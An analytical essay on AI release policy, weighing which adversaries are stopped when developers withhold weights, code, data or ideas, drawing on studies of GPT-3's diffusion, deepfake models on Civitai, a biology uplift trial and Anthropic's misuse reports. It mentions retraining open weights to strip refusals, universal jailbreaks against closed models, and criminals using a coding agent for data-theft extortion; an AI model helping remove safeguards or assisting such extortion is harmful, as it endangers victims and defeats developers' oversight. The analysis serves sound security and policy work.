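# Which adversaries are stopped when AI weights, code, data or ideas are withheld

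## What can be withheld, and from whom

A group that trains a new AI model has a paper explaining how it works, the code that ran the experiments, the training data and the model itself, and it can release any of these while withholding the others. Some developers withhold parts because they fear that criminals, terrorists or hostile governments would misuse them. Commercial rivalry is another reason to withhold them, and outsiders often cannot tell which motive led to the decision. Whatever the motive, the practical question is which adversaries withholding them stops.

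Withholding something stops only the adversaries who could have used it. A model file small enough to run on an ordinary laptop is very useful to an individual who wants to do harm, because it works immediately and no company can refuse a request or close an account. The same person can do nothing with a two-sentence description of a trick that makes training cheaper, which is valuable only to someone with a training run to use it on. A rival laboratory that already has better models has little use for the file, but if it is about to spend millions on a training run, it would pay a lot for the description. In the *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, the head of that AI company spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and of his worry that spies were after them.

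### The layers of a result

The habit of publishing in pieces comes from ordinary science. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in the AI research community, describes the routine. Researchers change something about how a model trains, compare the result with similar models and write a paper of about eight pages. They upload the code so that others can repeat the experiment, much as a biologist might share a lab notebook, and the trained model so that others can check that it performs as described. But anyone who downloads the model to check the result can also put it to use.

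A research result can be separated into five layers: the idea, the written method, the code, the training data and the weights. The layers differ in what someone who has one can do immediately and what that person must still find elsewhere.

An idea here means the knowledge that something works, and roughly how. RAND, an American research organisation, calls this an algorithmic insight. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that some insights fit into a few sentences of conversation. Someone who learns only the idea has nothing to run, but knows that a line of work succeeds and can avoid repeating other people's failed experiments. They still need the details, code, data, computing power and staff.

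Below, "idea" means a research insight about how to build a model, not an idea about how to do harm with one. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the term "attention hazard" for research that alerts adversaries to a use they had not thought of, such as cloning a voice for a phone scam. An idea for a harmful use can matter even to someone with no technical skill, provided a finished tool already exists.

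The written method is a paper's description of the work, detailed enough that a skilled reader could rebuild it. The reader has to write new code, which is called reimplementation, and then find the data and processors for training. Papers vary a lot in how much they reveal. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, note that papers tend to describe training strategies at a high level, while the code specifies them exactly.

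In a guide to the components of an AI model, Seger and colleagues distinguish several kinds of code. Training code lets its holder rebuild the architecture (the model's internal structure) and repeat the full training, given data and computing power. The tuned settings that go with it, called hyperparameters, let the holder skip an expensive search for good values. Inference code, which runs a finished model, is much less valuable because programmers can easily write their own version or have a chatbot write it, so a developer who withholds only this code withholds very little.

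Someone who has the training data can study what the model learned from and, if they also have the architecture and training code, train a model on it. Storage is seldom the obstacle. The Pile, a well-known public text collection, takes up about 1.3 terabytes. Developers have less control over training data than over the other layers because they often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights points out.

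The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Producing them takes the work of all the other layers plus a training run, which RAND's report estimates cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals or downloads the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this computing power costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The holder can also alter the model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning, and can run it without safeguards, meaning the refusals, monitoring and account bans that limit harmful use. Seger and colleagues judge that a graduate-level machine learning course provides enough knowledge for fine-tuning, though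 experience helps when a run goes wrong.

Even so, people cannot always use a file that has been published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates the availability of a component from its accessibility. By its figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, needs at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost about 200,000 dollars before servers. Renting hardware by the hour is far easier than buying it, but it takes an account, some money and some competence. Much smaller models can be made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, with eight billion weights, runs on a personal computer. The person with the grudge could use that file the same evening but would be unable to run the 405-billion-weight model.

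Hosted access lets people use a model without receiving its weights, code, data or ideas. The model stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests to it. This is the easiest arrangement for users, who need neither hardware nor skill because the developer handles storage and maintenance. The developer also keeps control of the model. It can refuse requests, inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, close accounts and decide how much access each user gets. A company that withholds a model's weights, making it a closed model, has usually sold hosted access to it, so a "withheld" model is rarely unavailable to the public.

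Computing power and tacit knowledge fall outside this scheme, because no one can withhold them by leaving a file off a website. Seger and colleagues describe tacit knowledge as things known only to certain researchers and engineers inside AI laboratories, which are often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models. This knowledge moves mostly with the people who have it.

### Four classes of actor

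What a holder "must still find" depends on who the holder is. Four classes cover most of the cases that a developer worries about.

A low-skill misuser is a person who can run finished tools but cannot build or adapt models. A capable group is a criminal, terrorist or private group with professional skills and up to about a million dollars to spend on an operation. A well-funded lab can pay for large training runs and employs people who have done them. A state programme is a government effort that can fund training, recruit experts and run intelligence operations.

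*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of its staged release of GPT-2, similarly sorted malicious actors into three tiers: low-skilled people with few resources, programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed ones. The list leaves out rival laboratories because they are not malicious in the usual sense, but any decision about withholding should consider them too. A lab that rebuilds a result may publish what the original developer held back, in which case withholding only delayed its release.

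Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that finished software mainly helps people with minimal technical ability, while models, training data and code help those with some ability but no access to first-rate researchers. The distinction is sound, but the second group is too broad for large models, because weights are close to a finished product and training code is of little use without a large computing budget. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the computing for a frontier model cost 10 to 100 million dollars, and concluded that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could realistically afford it. At that time, then, a capable group differed from a well-funded lab mainly in money and processors.

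The classes of adversary also differ enormously in size. At the same Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei described a model that could guide an unskilled person through work on biological or chemical weapons that now takes something like a doctorate in virology. He estimated that, without safeguards, such a model would raise the number of people able to do great harm from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. His figures are round and he gave no derivation, but the increase he described explains why developers worry so much about people who are individually the least capable adversaries.

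### RAND's scale measures the ability to steal

Writing about AI security often uses another ranking, the five levels of "operational capacity" defined in RAND's 2024 report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse them unchanged. Each level covers attacks of roughly the stated size or smaller. The last column gives the closest match among the four classes above, though the match is loose.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Examples RAND gives | Closest class |
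|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Low-skill misuser, at best |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Between low-skill misuser and capable group |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Capable group |
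| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | State programme |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | State programme |

The levels grade operations, and one actor can run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 for a few targets. A developer whose secret would interest a foreign government only mildly should therefore plan for OC4. RAND also warns that the levels are points on a continuum, and that each includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

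That last property does not carry over to using what an operation brings in. A disgruntled senior researcher is at OC3 because of the access the job gives, and could leave with an idea that is very valuable to someone else, but cannot train a model at home. A well-funded lab may never attempt a break-in, and so has no place on RAND's scale, but it can use almost any layer that becomes public. A low-skill misuser steals nothing, but can use what others leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, as Seger and colleagues recount, the weights were on the open internet, available to people who could never have obtained them on their own.

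Adversaries' ability to steal affects how long a withheld layer stays withheld, while their ability to use it affects who gains if it gets out or the developer publishes it. The thief and the user may be different parties. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that a thief without computing power could sell an insight to a buyer who has it.

### When an omission stops someone

An actor's bottleneck is the input it needs but cannot supply for itself. The rule to test for each layer is that withholding it stops an actor only if the layer is the actor's bottleneck and the actor cannot get a substitute.

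Withholding something stops an adversary only if the adversary needs it and has no close substitute. Suppose a developer publishes a paper but withholds the weights. A low-skill misuser cannot turn a paper into a model, so withholding the weights stops that person unless an existing open-weight model does the job nearly as well. A state programme that can train its own model from the paper would find the weights convenient but does not need them. If the developer instead publishes the weights and withholds the training code, the low-skill misuser loses nothing, having no use for the code, and a capable group loses little, because it can run and adapt the model without it.

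Once an actor obtains the layer it lacked, the next missing input also becomes a bottleneck. Published code for a frontier model, for example, still leaves most groups short of money and processors. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two separately harmless publications combine into something dangerous. The second may supply the last thing some group lacked. Anyone who applies the rule therefore has to consider the withheld layer alongside everything the actor can already get, including other people's releases.

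Withholding a layer (weights, code, data or ideas) can stop an actor, slow it or leave it unaffected. Whether it stops the actor depends on the period considered, because computing gets cheaper, people rediscover ideas, and few omissions work forever. Withholding stops an actor that can obtain neither the layer nor a substitute during the period that matters to the decision. It slows an actor that obtains one of them by another route, and the delay is the time that route takes.

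Withholding that only slows adversaries helps if defenders use the delay to prepare, for example by patching software, training detectors or warning likely victims. If nobody does, it only postpones the harm. OpenAI hoped defenders would prepare when it spread GPT-2's release over nine months. Ovadya and Whittlestone report this view alongside the opposite one, common among sceptics, that restriction is futile in the long run if the incentives to build something are strong and the obstacles low. A developer who expects withholding to stop adversaries, when it will only slow them, is unlikely to ask anyone to prepare.

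Withholding something can leave an actor unaffected for two opposite reasons. It fails against a state programme that already has an equivalent model. A low-skill misuser, on the other hand, could not have used an unpublished training trick anyway, so publishing it would have been safe as far as that person is concerned. Both actors carry on as before, so the developer has to know what each one already has to tell the cases apart.

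## Working out what each kind of actor lacks

An analyst can work out what an actor lacks only for a specific harm, because different harms need different inputs. Flooding a social network with propaganda takes a moderately good language model and people who can manage thousands of accounts. Making a pathogen takes laboratory technique and somewhere to work unseen, and a language model can help with only part of that.

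Once the developer has chosen a harm, it lists the inputs an actor would need to cause it. Most cases are covered by seven inputs: computing power, machine-learning talent, data, ideas, skill in the target field, money and freedom from detection. Computing power needs separate entries for training and running a model, since training a large model takes far more of it. Skill in the target field means the skills the harm requires apart from AI, such as laboratory technique. Freedom from detection means working without a company, a bank or the police noticing.

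For each class of actor, the developer then marks each input as something the actor has, can buy, or cannot get within the period that matters. The developer also prices the inputs marked "can buy" and adds up the prices, because a group with a million dollars may be able to afford the processors or the engineers but not both.

The inputs marked "cannot get" are the bottlenecks. Withholding can slow an actor that has no bottlenecks, but it can't stop one. Training code replaces only part of the talent, while weights replace the training computation, the people who ran it, the data and the ideas.

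Suppose a developer publishes a paper about a powerful new model and sells hosted access to it, but keeps the weights and training code private. Each actor wants a comparable model under its own control. The entries below are rough judgements about a typical actor of each kind.

| Input | Low-skill misuser | Capable group | Well-funded lab | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to train | Cannot get | Cannot get for a frontier model | Has or can buy | Has or can buy, though states differ widely |
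| Computing power to run a finished model | Has enough for small models | Can buy | Has | Has |
| Machine-learning talent | Cannot get | Can hire engineers, but rarely people who have done large training runs | Has | Can recruit, or can pay a company that has it |
| Data | Public collections, but cannot use them | Public collections | Has | Has or can buy |
| Ideas | Published ones, but cannot use them | Published ones | Has most; lacks rivals' secrets | Published ones; can try to steal the rest |
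| Skill in the target field | Usually cannot get | Has it in its own trade | Can hire, if it needs any | Has or can recruit |
| Money | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Up to about $1 million | Tens of millions or more | Seldom the limit |
| Freedom from detection | Little on a hosted service | Some, at a cost | Rarely needs it | Has, on its own machines |
| **Bottleneck** | **A finished model it can run, then skill in the target field** | **The weights, or the computing power and talent to replace them** | **Rivals' unpublished ideas** | **Usually none that lasts; talent takes longest** |

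### How GPT-3 spread

Something very close to this happened in 2020, when OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It later sold hosted access but kept the weights to itself. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, used nine case studies to trace what other developers did next. Besides GPT-3 itself, six of the models resembled it in design and purpose and were about as capable or better. Cottier included the other two, which were clearly weaker, for other reasons.

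DeepMind, then Google's sister laboratory, finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not release the weights. Outsiders could not obtain the weights of a model about as good as GPT-3 until May 2022, 23 months after the paper, when Meta offered OPT-175B. It scored about two percentage points below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, and Cottier counted it as just equal. Researchers had to apply for access, and he estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get approval.

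The 23 months combine the time others needed to catch up with the time before one of them wanted to give its model away, so they do not measure how long it takes to build such a model. Several other companies had trained models of GPT-3's class in the meantime and had not made the weights widely available. The delay before release depends on motives that could easily have been different.

Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% confidence interval $5 million to $33 million) and that OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. GPT-3's core team had 25 people and OPT-175B's had 11. He attributed much of the saving to Meta's Nvidia processors, which could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Published methods and free software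 for large-scale training also made OPT-175B easier to train.

Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class had come from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, working either alone or with academics or a state body. He found none made by academics alone, very small companies, independent groups or in-house state laboratories, even though a final training run at $1.7 million looks almost affordable for a capable group with a million dollars.

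His estimates of how money and talent trade off help explain this. He thought that a team with about $2 million for computing would have had to train almost without waste, which took people and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, four people with two years of combined full-time experience on models of a billion weights or more could have managed, because they could afford more failed attempts. A group with little money therefore needs more skilled people than a well-funded one, but is less able to hire them.

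Data and ideas held these developers back much less. Cottier estimated that producing GPT-3's raw training data would have cost about $660,000, roughly a thirtieth of a typical project's total computing cost, and that salaries came to about $1.7 million, roughly a sixteenth. Most of the relevant ideas had been published. He therefore ranked computing power as the main obstacle, followed by the expertise to train very large models.

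EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to copy GPT-3 and had not succeeded when Cottier wrote, although a cloud company had given it free use of processors. It got as far as a model with 20 billion weights. Cottier estimated that the lack of published training code delayed that model by two months, and the lack of a large enough dataset and the code to process one delayed it by another four weeks. Missing code delayed Meta by only about two weeks, probably because Meta had more engineers and more experience. EleutherAI saved about a month, by his estimate, by copying GPT-3's published hyperparameters instead of searching for its own. He also estimated that a full set of such settings saves a replicator around 8% of its computing cost. All of these estimates have wide ranges.

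### What Google and DeepMind lacked

Google and DeepMind already had the processors, engineers and data. In Cottier's account, they lacked conviction because they did not yet appreciate how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improve as developers make them larger. OpenAI's paper convinced them of both. Withholding the weights did not slow them, because they could train their own model once they believed it was worthwhile.

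The paper could convince a university group that scaling works, but the group still had no way to pay for a training run. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor that sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and free training software, but publicity could only speed up developers who had, or could find, the computing power to act on it.

How much the paper mattered depends on how soon somebody else would have found the same thing. Cottier guessed that another developer would have taken six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months, to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it (the patterns relating a model's performance to its size, data and training computation). Some evidence suggests that DeepMind needed less persuading than his account implies. Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, has said that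 the laboratory was already scaling up its language models when GPT-3 appeared and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". If so, the paper may only have brought forward a decision that DeepMind was close to making.

Cottier reported medium to high confidence in his description of events and low to medium confidence in his predictions. He also warned that his numerical estimates often span a factor of ten and that his cases all come from one narrow kind of AI. The broad contrast between developers who lacked conviction and developers who lacked computing power does not depend on any one of those numbers. The six-month figure does, so another idea would need a fresh estimate.

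### Downloading a model and using someone else's

BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size, was released in July 2022 by BigScience, a large research collaboration. Anyone could download its weights, while GPT-3 was available only as a service. Cottier's companion piece, *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, compares what it took to use each model.

| | BLOOM, on rented processors | GPT-3, through OpenAI's service |
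|---|---|---|
| Cost of 150 million English words | $240 | $4,000 |
| Skill needed | A top-percentile computer science graduate with a relevant course, working for three months | Almost none |
| Who could do it | About 5,000 people (90% interval 100 to 45,000) | Nearly anyone OpenAI accepted as a customer |
| Supervision | None by the developer | OpenAI reviewed uses and could refuse them |

The $240 covers one day on eight processors at a combined $10 an hour, but that rate required a three-month commitment, so the minimum price was nearer $22,000. A few pages of text from OpenAI's service would have cost a few cents, so running BLOOM was worthwhile only for people who needed enormous quantities of text or did not want OpenAI to see what they were doing.

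Cottier estimated the cost of a disinformation campaign that would produce as much text as 1% of Twitter's daily posts for a year. With BLOOM, computing would cost about $160,000 and ten developers and engineers working for about three months would cost $250,000, so the whole campaign would fit within a million-dollar budget. With GPT-3, the text alone would cost $1.9 million, assuming OpenAI allowed it. Cottier did not check whether BLOOM wrote well enough to fool anyone. A group with a million-dollar budget could not have trained such a model, but once someone else had published the weights, it needed only some ordinary hiring.

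The figure of 5,000 people is probably too low. A reader was surprised that running BLOOM should be so hard, and Cottier replied that "maybe it's basically plug-and-play" on the right rented machine. He had not tried it himself, and he had lowered an earlier estimate after an objection from someone at an AI laboratory who was not a machine-learning practitioner.

Other people could also easily remove the skill barrier. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered BLOOM through a web page that anyone with an email address could use. Once weights are public, one competent person with a motive can build an easy-to-use tool around them, so the difficulty of running the weights will probably not keep low-skill misusers out for long. A third party that hosts the model can refuse requests to its version, but the developer that trained the model cannot.

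Cottier had also estimated that even the largest worthwhile use of such a model would cost about a fifth as much as developing it. He corrected this in February 2023, writing that running the most commercially successful models takes far more computing power in total than developing them. The correction matters for companies that serve millions of customers, but not for a misuser who needs one copy running for a month.

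### What has become cheaper since 2022

The cost of staying at the frontier has risen steeply, and no capable group will be able to afford it. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) finds that the estimated cost of the most expensive training run to date has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023.

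The training computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate differ. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated in December 2025 that it falls about sixfold each year. An older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, was about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a 16- to 60-fold fall each year for developers catching up to existing capabilities. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong posting objected that the high figure rests mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used huge amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, the commenter argued, which makes almost any successor look efficient.

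The table changes with the assumed rate of progress. If hardware prices stay the same, the capability of a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years at the old rate, $2.8 million at Epoch AI's and $400,000 at the bottom of MIRI's range. Only the last is within a capable group's budget. The objection to MIRI's figure is a good one for measuring progress in general, but an adversary copying an inefficient model does get the large saving, so the right rate depends on how efficiently the original developer trained the model.

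Small actors may gain less from better methods than these averages suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help only in large training runs and do little, or even hurt, in small ones. Reading about such a technique could help a well-funded lab a great deal but a group with a few dozen processors hardly at all.

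Public guesses about what a leading model costs to train have tended to be too high. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns such a figure into money:

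cost = operations ÷ (processor's peak speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × hourly price

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $120 million to $560 million, and one of 10^25 a tenth as much, assuming processors that are capable of about 10^15 operations a second, achieve 15 to 35% of that in training, and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Newer processors would lower the cost per operation. Models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning after the main training would cost more per operation, because that stage uses processors less efficiently.

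backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, read the disclosure as bad news for any plan that relies on watching large computing clusters, since dangerous models may need less than the planners assumed. A reply noted that the disclosure covers "most" of the models, so the largest ones may well have taken more. In either case a fixed limit on computing power catches more developers every year. Epoch AI has projected that the number of models above any given threshold will keep growing.

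The final training run is also a small part of what the first developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 12% of $216 million at Z.ai and 23% of $141 million at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went largely on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower who knows which experiments worked can in principle skip most of that spending, but the evidence that followers do this is weak. MiniMax's higher share fits the theory, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive.

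The cost of talent is harder to work out. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that research staff account for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, a much larger share than Cottier found for GPT-3's imitators. Since then, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, and the company now measures how much of its AI research is done by AI. If hosted models can do this work for paying customers, a capable group can make up for a shortage of engineers more easily than it could in 2022, although the company selling the service can see what the group is building.

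Cheaper labour does not remove the need for processors. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times the labour with the same processors speeds up progress only about 3.5 times. The exponents are a modelling choice, based on the reasoning that researchers without processors cannot find out which of their ideas work.

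Training a model like GPT-3 no longer looks impossible for a capable group. At Denain and Wu's prices, the computation OpenAI used, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would cost between $0.4 million and $1.8 million, and better methods would cut that further. But the group has little reason to do this, since much better models are free to download. It now lacks whatever separates those models from the best closed ones, and it still cannot afford the training needed to close that gap.

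For a well-funded lab, the shortage has moved towards ideas. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, examined Anthropic's internal work for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial interest in secrecy, but it would have had little reason to make these redactions if its rivals lacked only processors.

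### Two errors in filling in the table

The most common error is to treat all adversaries as one group. People who argue that withholding a model is pointless because adversaries will build their own are thinking of a different actor from people who argue that it is vital because adversaries will abuse it. For example, a prediction in June 2020 that withholding GPT-3's weights would not stop others for even a year would have been right about DeepMind but wrong about almost everyone else.

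The other error is to assume that a state lacks the same things as a hobbyist. A state programme that can pay for a training run may care less about the weights than about a description of which approach worked, or the person who can explain it. The mistake is natural for a researcher because the weights are the most expensive thing a developer has and the hardest for a private person to replace. A developer who guards the weight files but lets staff discuss unpublished methods at conferences has planned only for hobbyists.

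Even states can lack some of what they need to train a large model. Cottier found no publicly known model of GPT-3's class that a state laboratory had built alone. The governments in his survey worked through companies and universities, as France did when it supplied about €3 million worth of computing for BLOOM. His search would have missed any secret intelligence project. But if governments with ample money preferred to pay others to train their models, they probably found experienced staff the hardest thing to get.

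## What withholding the weights stops

Withholding the weights works best against people who could never build a model themselves, because they need a finished model and a weights file is nearly that. Accidentally releasing the weights would also be worse than accidentally releasing the code, data or ideas.

### Why a release is permanent

While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can investigate suspicious requests, close accounts and fix a fault for every user at once. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads the file can copy it and pass it on to any number of others. The developer can take down its download page, but the copies keep working. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights leaves out published models because guarding any one copy of them no longer has any value.

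Many honest users want this freedom from oversight. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, notes that people can run such a model without sharing their data with its developer, which matters in healthcare and finance. It also notes that this makes misuse harder to monitor.

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but the refusal behavior is stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Scott Alexander points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that anybody can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack.

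Some open-weight models hardly need retraining to remove their refusals. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, by a few months in capability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of openness, because Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and may have put little work into refusals. But even a more careful developer could not have stopped someone from retraining the released weights to remove the refusals.

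Closed models can be jailbroken too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals on almost any subject) for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can patch those models, but Z.ai cannot patch the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

A developer that wrongly withholds weights loses some time but can still publish them later, whereas it cannot take back weights it has published. This is a strong reason for caution when the developer is unsure what a model can do, but not when equally good weights are already public.

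Alexander accepts most of this and still would not campaign for a ban on open weights. He expects AI to make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and governments would then react hard. He also notes that most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. But a ban passed after the first attack stops new releases without erasing old ones, so it works only if the models already in circulation by then are not much more dangerous than the one behind the attack. Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt in the interval when a warning would help.

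### Deepfakes and the people who download them

The trade in deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people) gives the clearest evidence that low-skill misusers depend on other people's files. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by their uploaders on Civitai, a site where people share image generators. These models were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Typically, someone had trained an open-weight image model a little further on pictures of one person. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 deepfake models. They found that 96% depicted women, and they found no sign that any of the women had consented.

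These models were easy to make. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures, and according to an online tutorial the job took 15 minutes on 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a high-end gaming card has. Most people just downloaded models that others had made. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded any, and one of them had uploaded 975. On average, there were more than 5,000 downloads per uploader.

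Neither the uploaders nor the downloaders could have built the underlying generators, chiefly Stable Diffusion from Stability AI and Flux from Black Forest Labs. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. The timing is consistent with users having waited for a better model, though it does not prove that Flux caused the jump. If both companies had kept their weights private and sold hosted access, output filters would have made deepfakes much harder to produce, as Hawkins and colleagues say they do on closed services. If only one had done so, users could have moved to the other's model.

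Sites that host such files have some influence over who finds them. Among popular variants of the two model families, the researchers found 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, which forbids content published without the subject's consent. They filtered the two sites differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable. A user who finds nothing on one site can go to the other.

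The download count doesn't measure how many people used the models or how many images they made, because some users downloaded many models, some probably never ran them, and a single copy can generate any number of images. The count also excludes any models shared in private groups. These limitations don't weaken the main finding that far more people downloaded these tools than made them.

### A trial in which access to AI was not enough

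A person who gets the model can make a deepfake with only a computer, but for harms that require physical work, they may still lack something else they need. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the ordinary internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted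 them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people in the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

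So few people finished that the main comparison is weak evidence. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper end of the pooled range is more useful because it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on computer-based biology problems rather than laboratory work, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but together they suggest that a lack of practical skill held the laboratory novices back more than a lack of information did. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

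The trial's organisers used models without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so participants who used them had roughly the same help as a novice who downloaded weights of the same quality and stripped out the refusals. Withholding the weights from that novice in 2025 would have removed a modest advantage at most. The huge increase in dangerous people that Amodei forecast had not arrived with the models in this trial.

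Those models are now more than a year old, however, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants could not study outside the sessions, and their only training in AI was a four-hour introduction. But the trial was easier than real life in other ways, because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. The trial tested only novices, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so a capable group that includes a trained biologist may gain more from the same weights than a beginner.

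### Misuse of a closed model

A company that sells hosted access to a model gives misusers most of the benefit of the finished product without giving them the weights. Anthropic has never released the weights of its Claude models, and its published accounts of the misuse it catches show both what this arrangement allows and what it stops.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a British seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude, yet offered packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. A more skilled criminal in the same report used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data in about a month from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid, sometimes demanding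 more than $500,000. Anthropic thought the operation showed one person doing the work of a criminal team.

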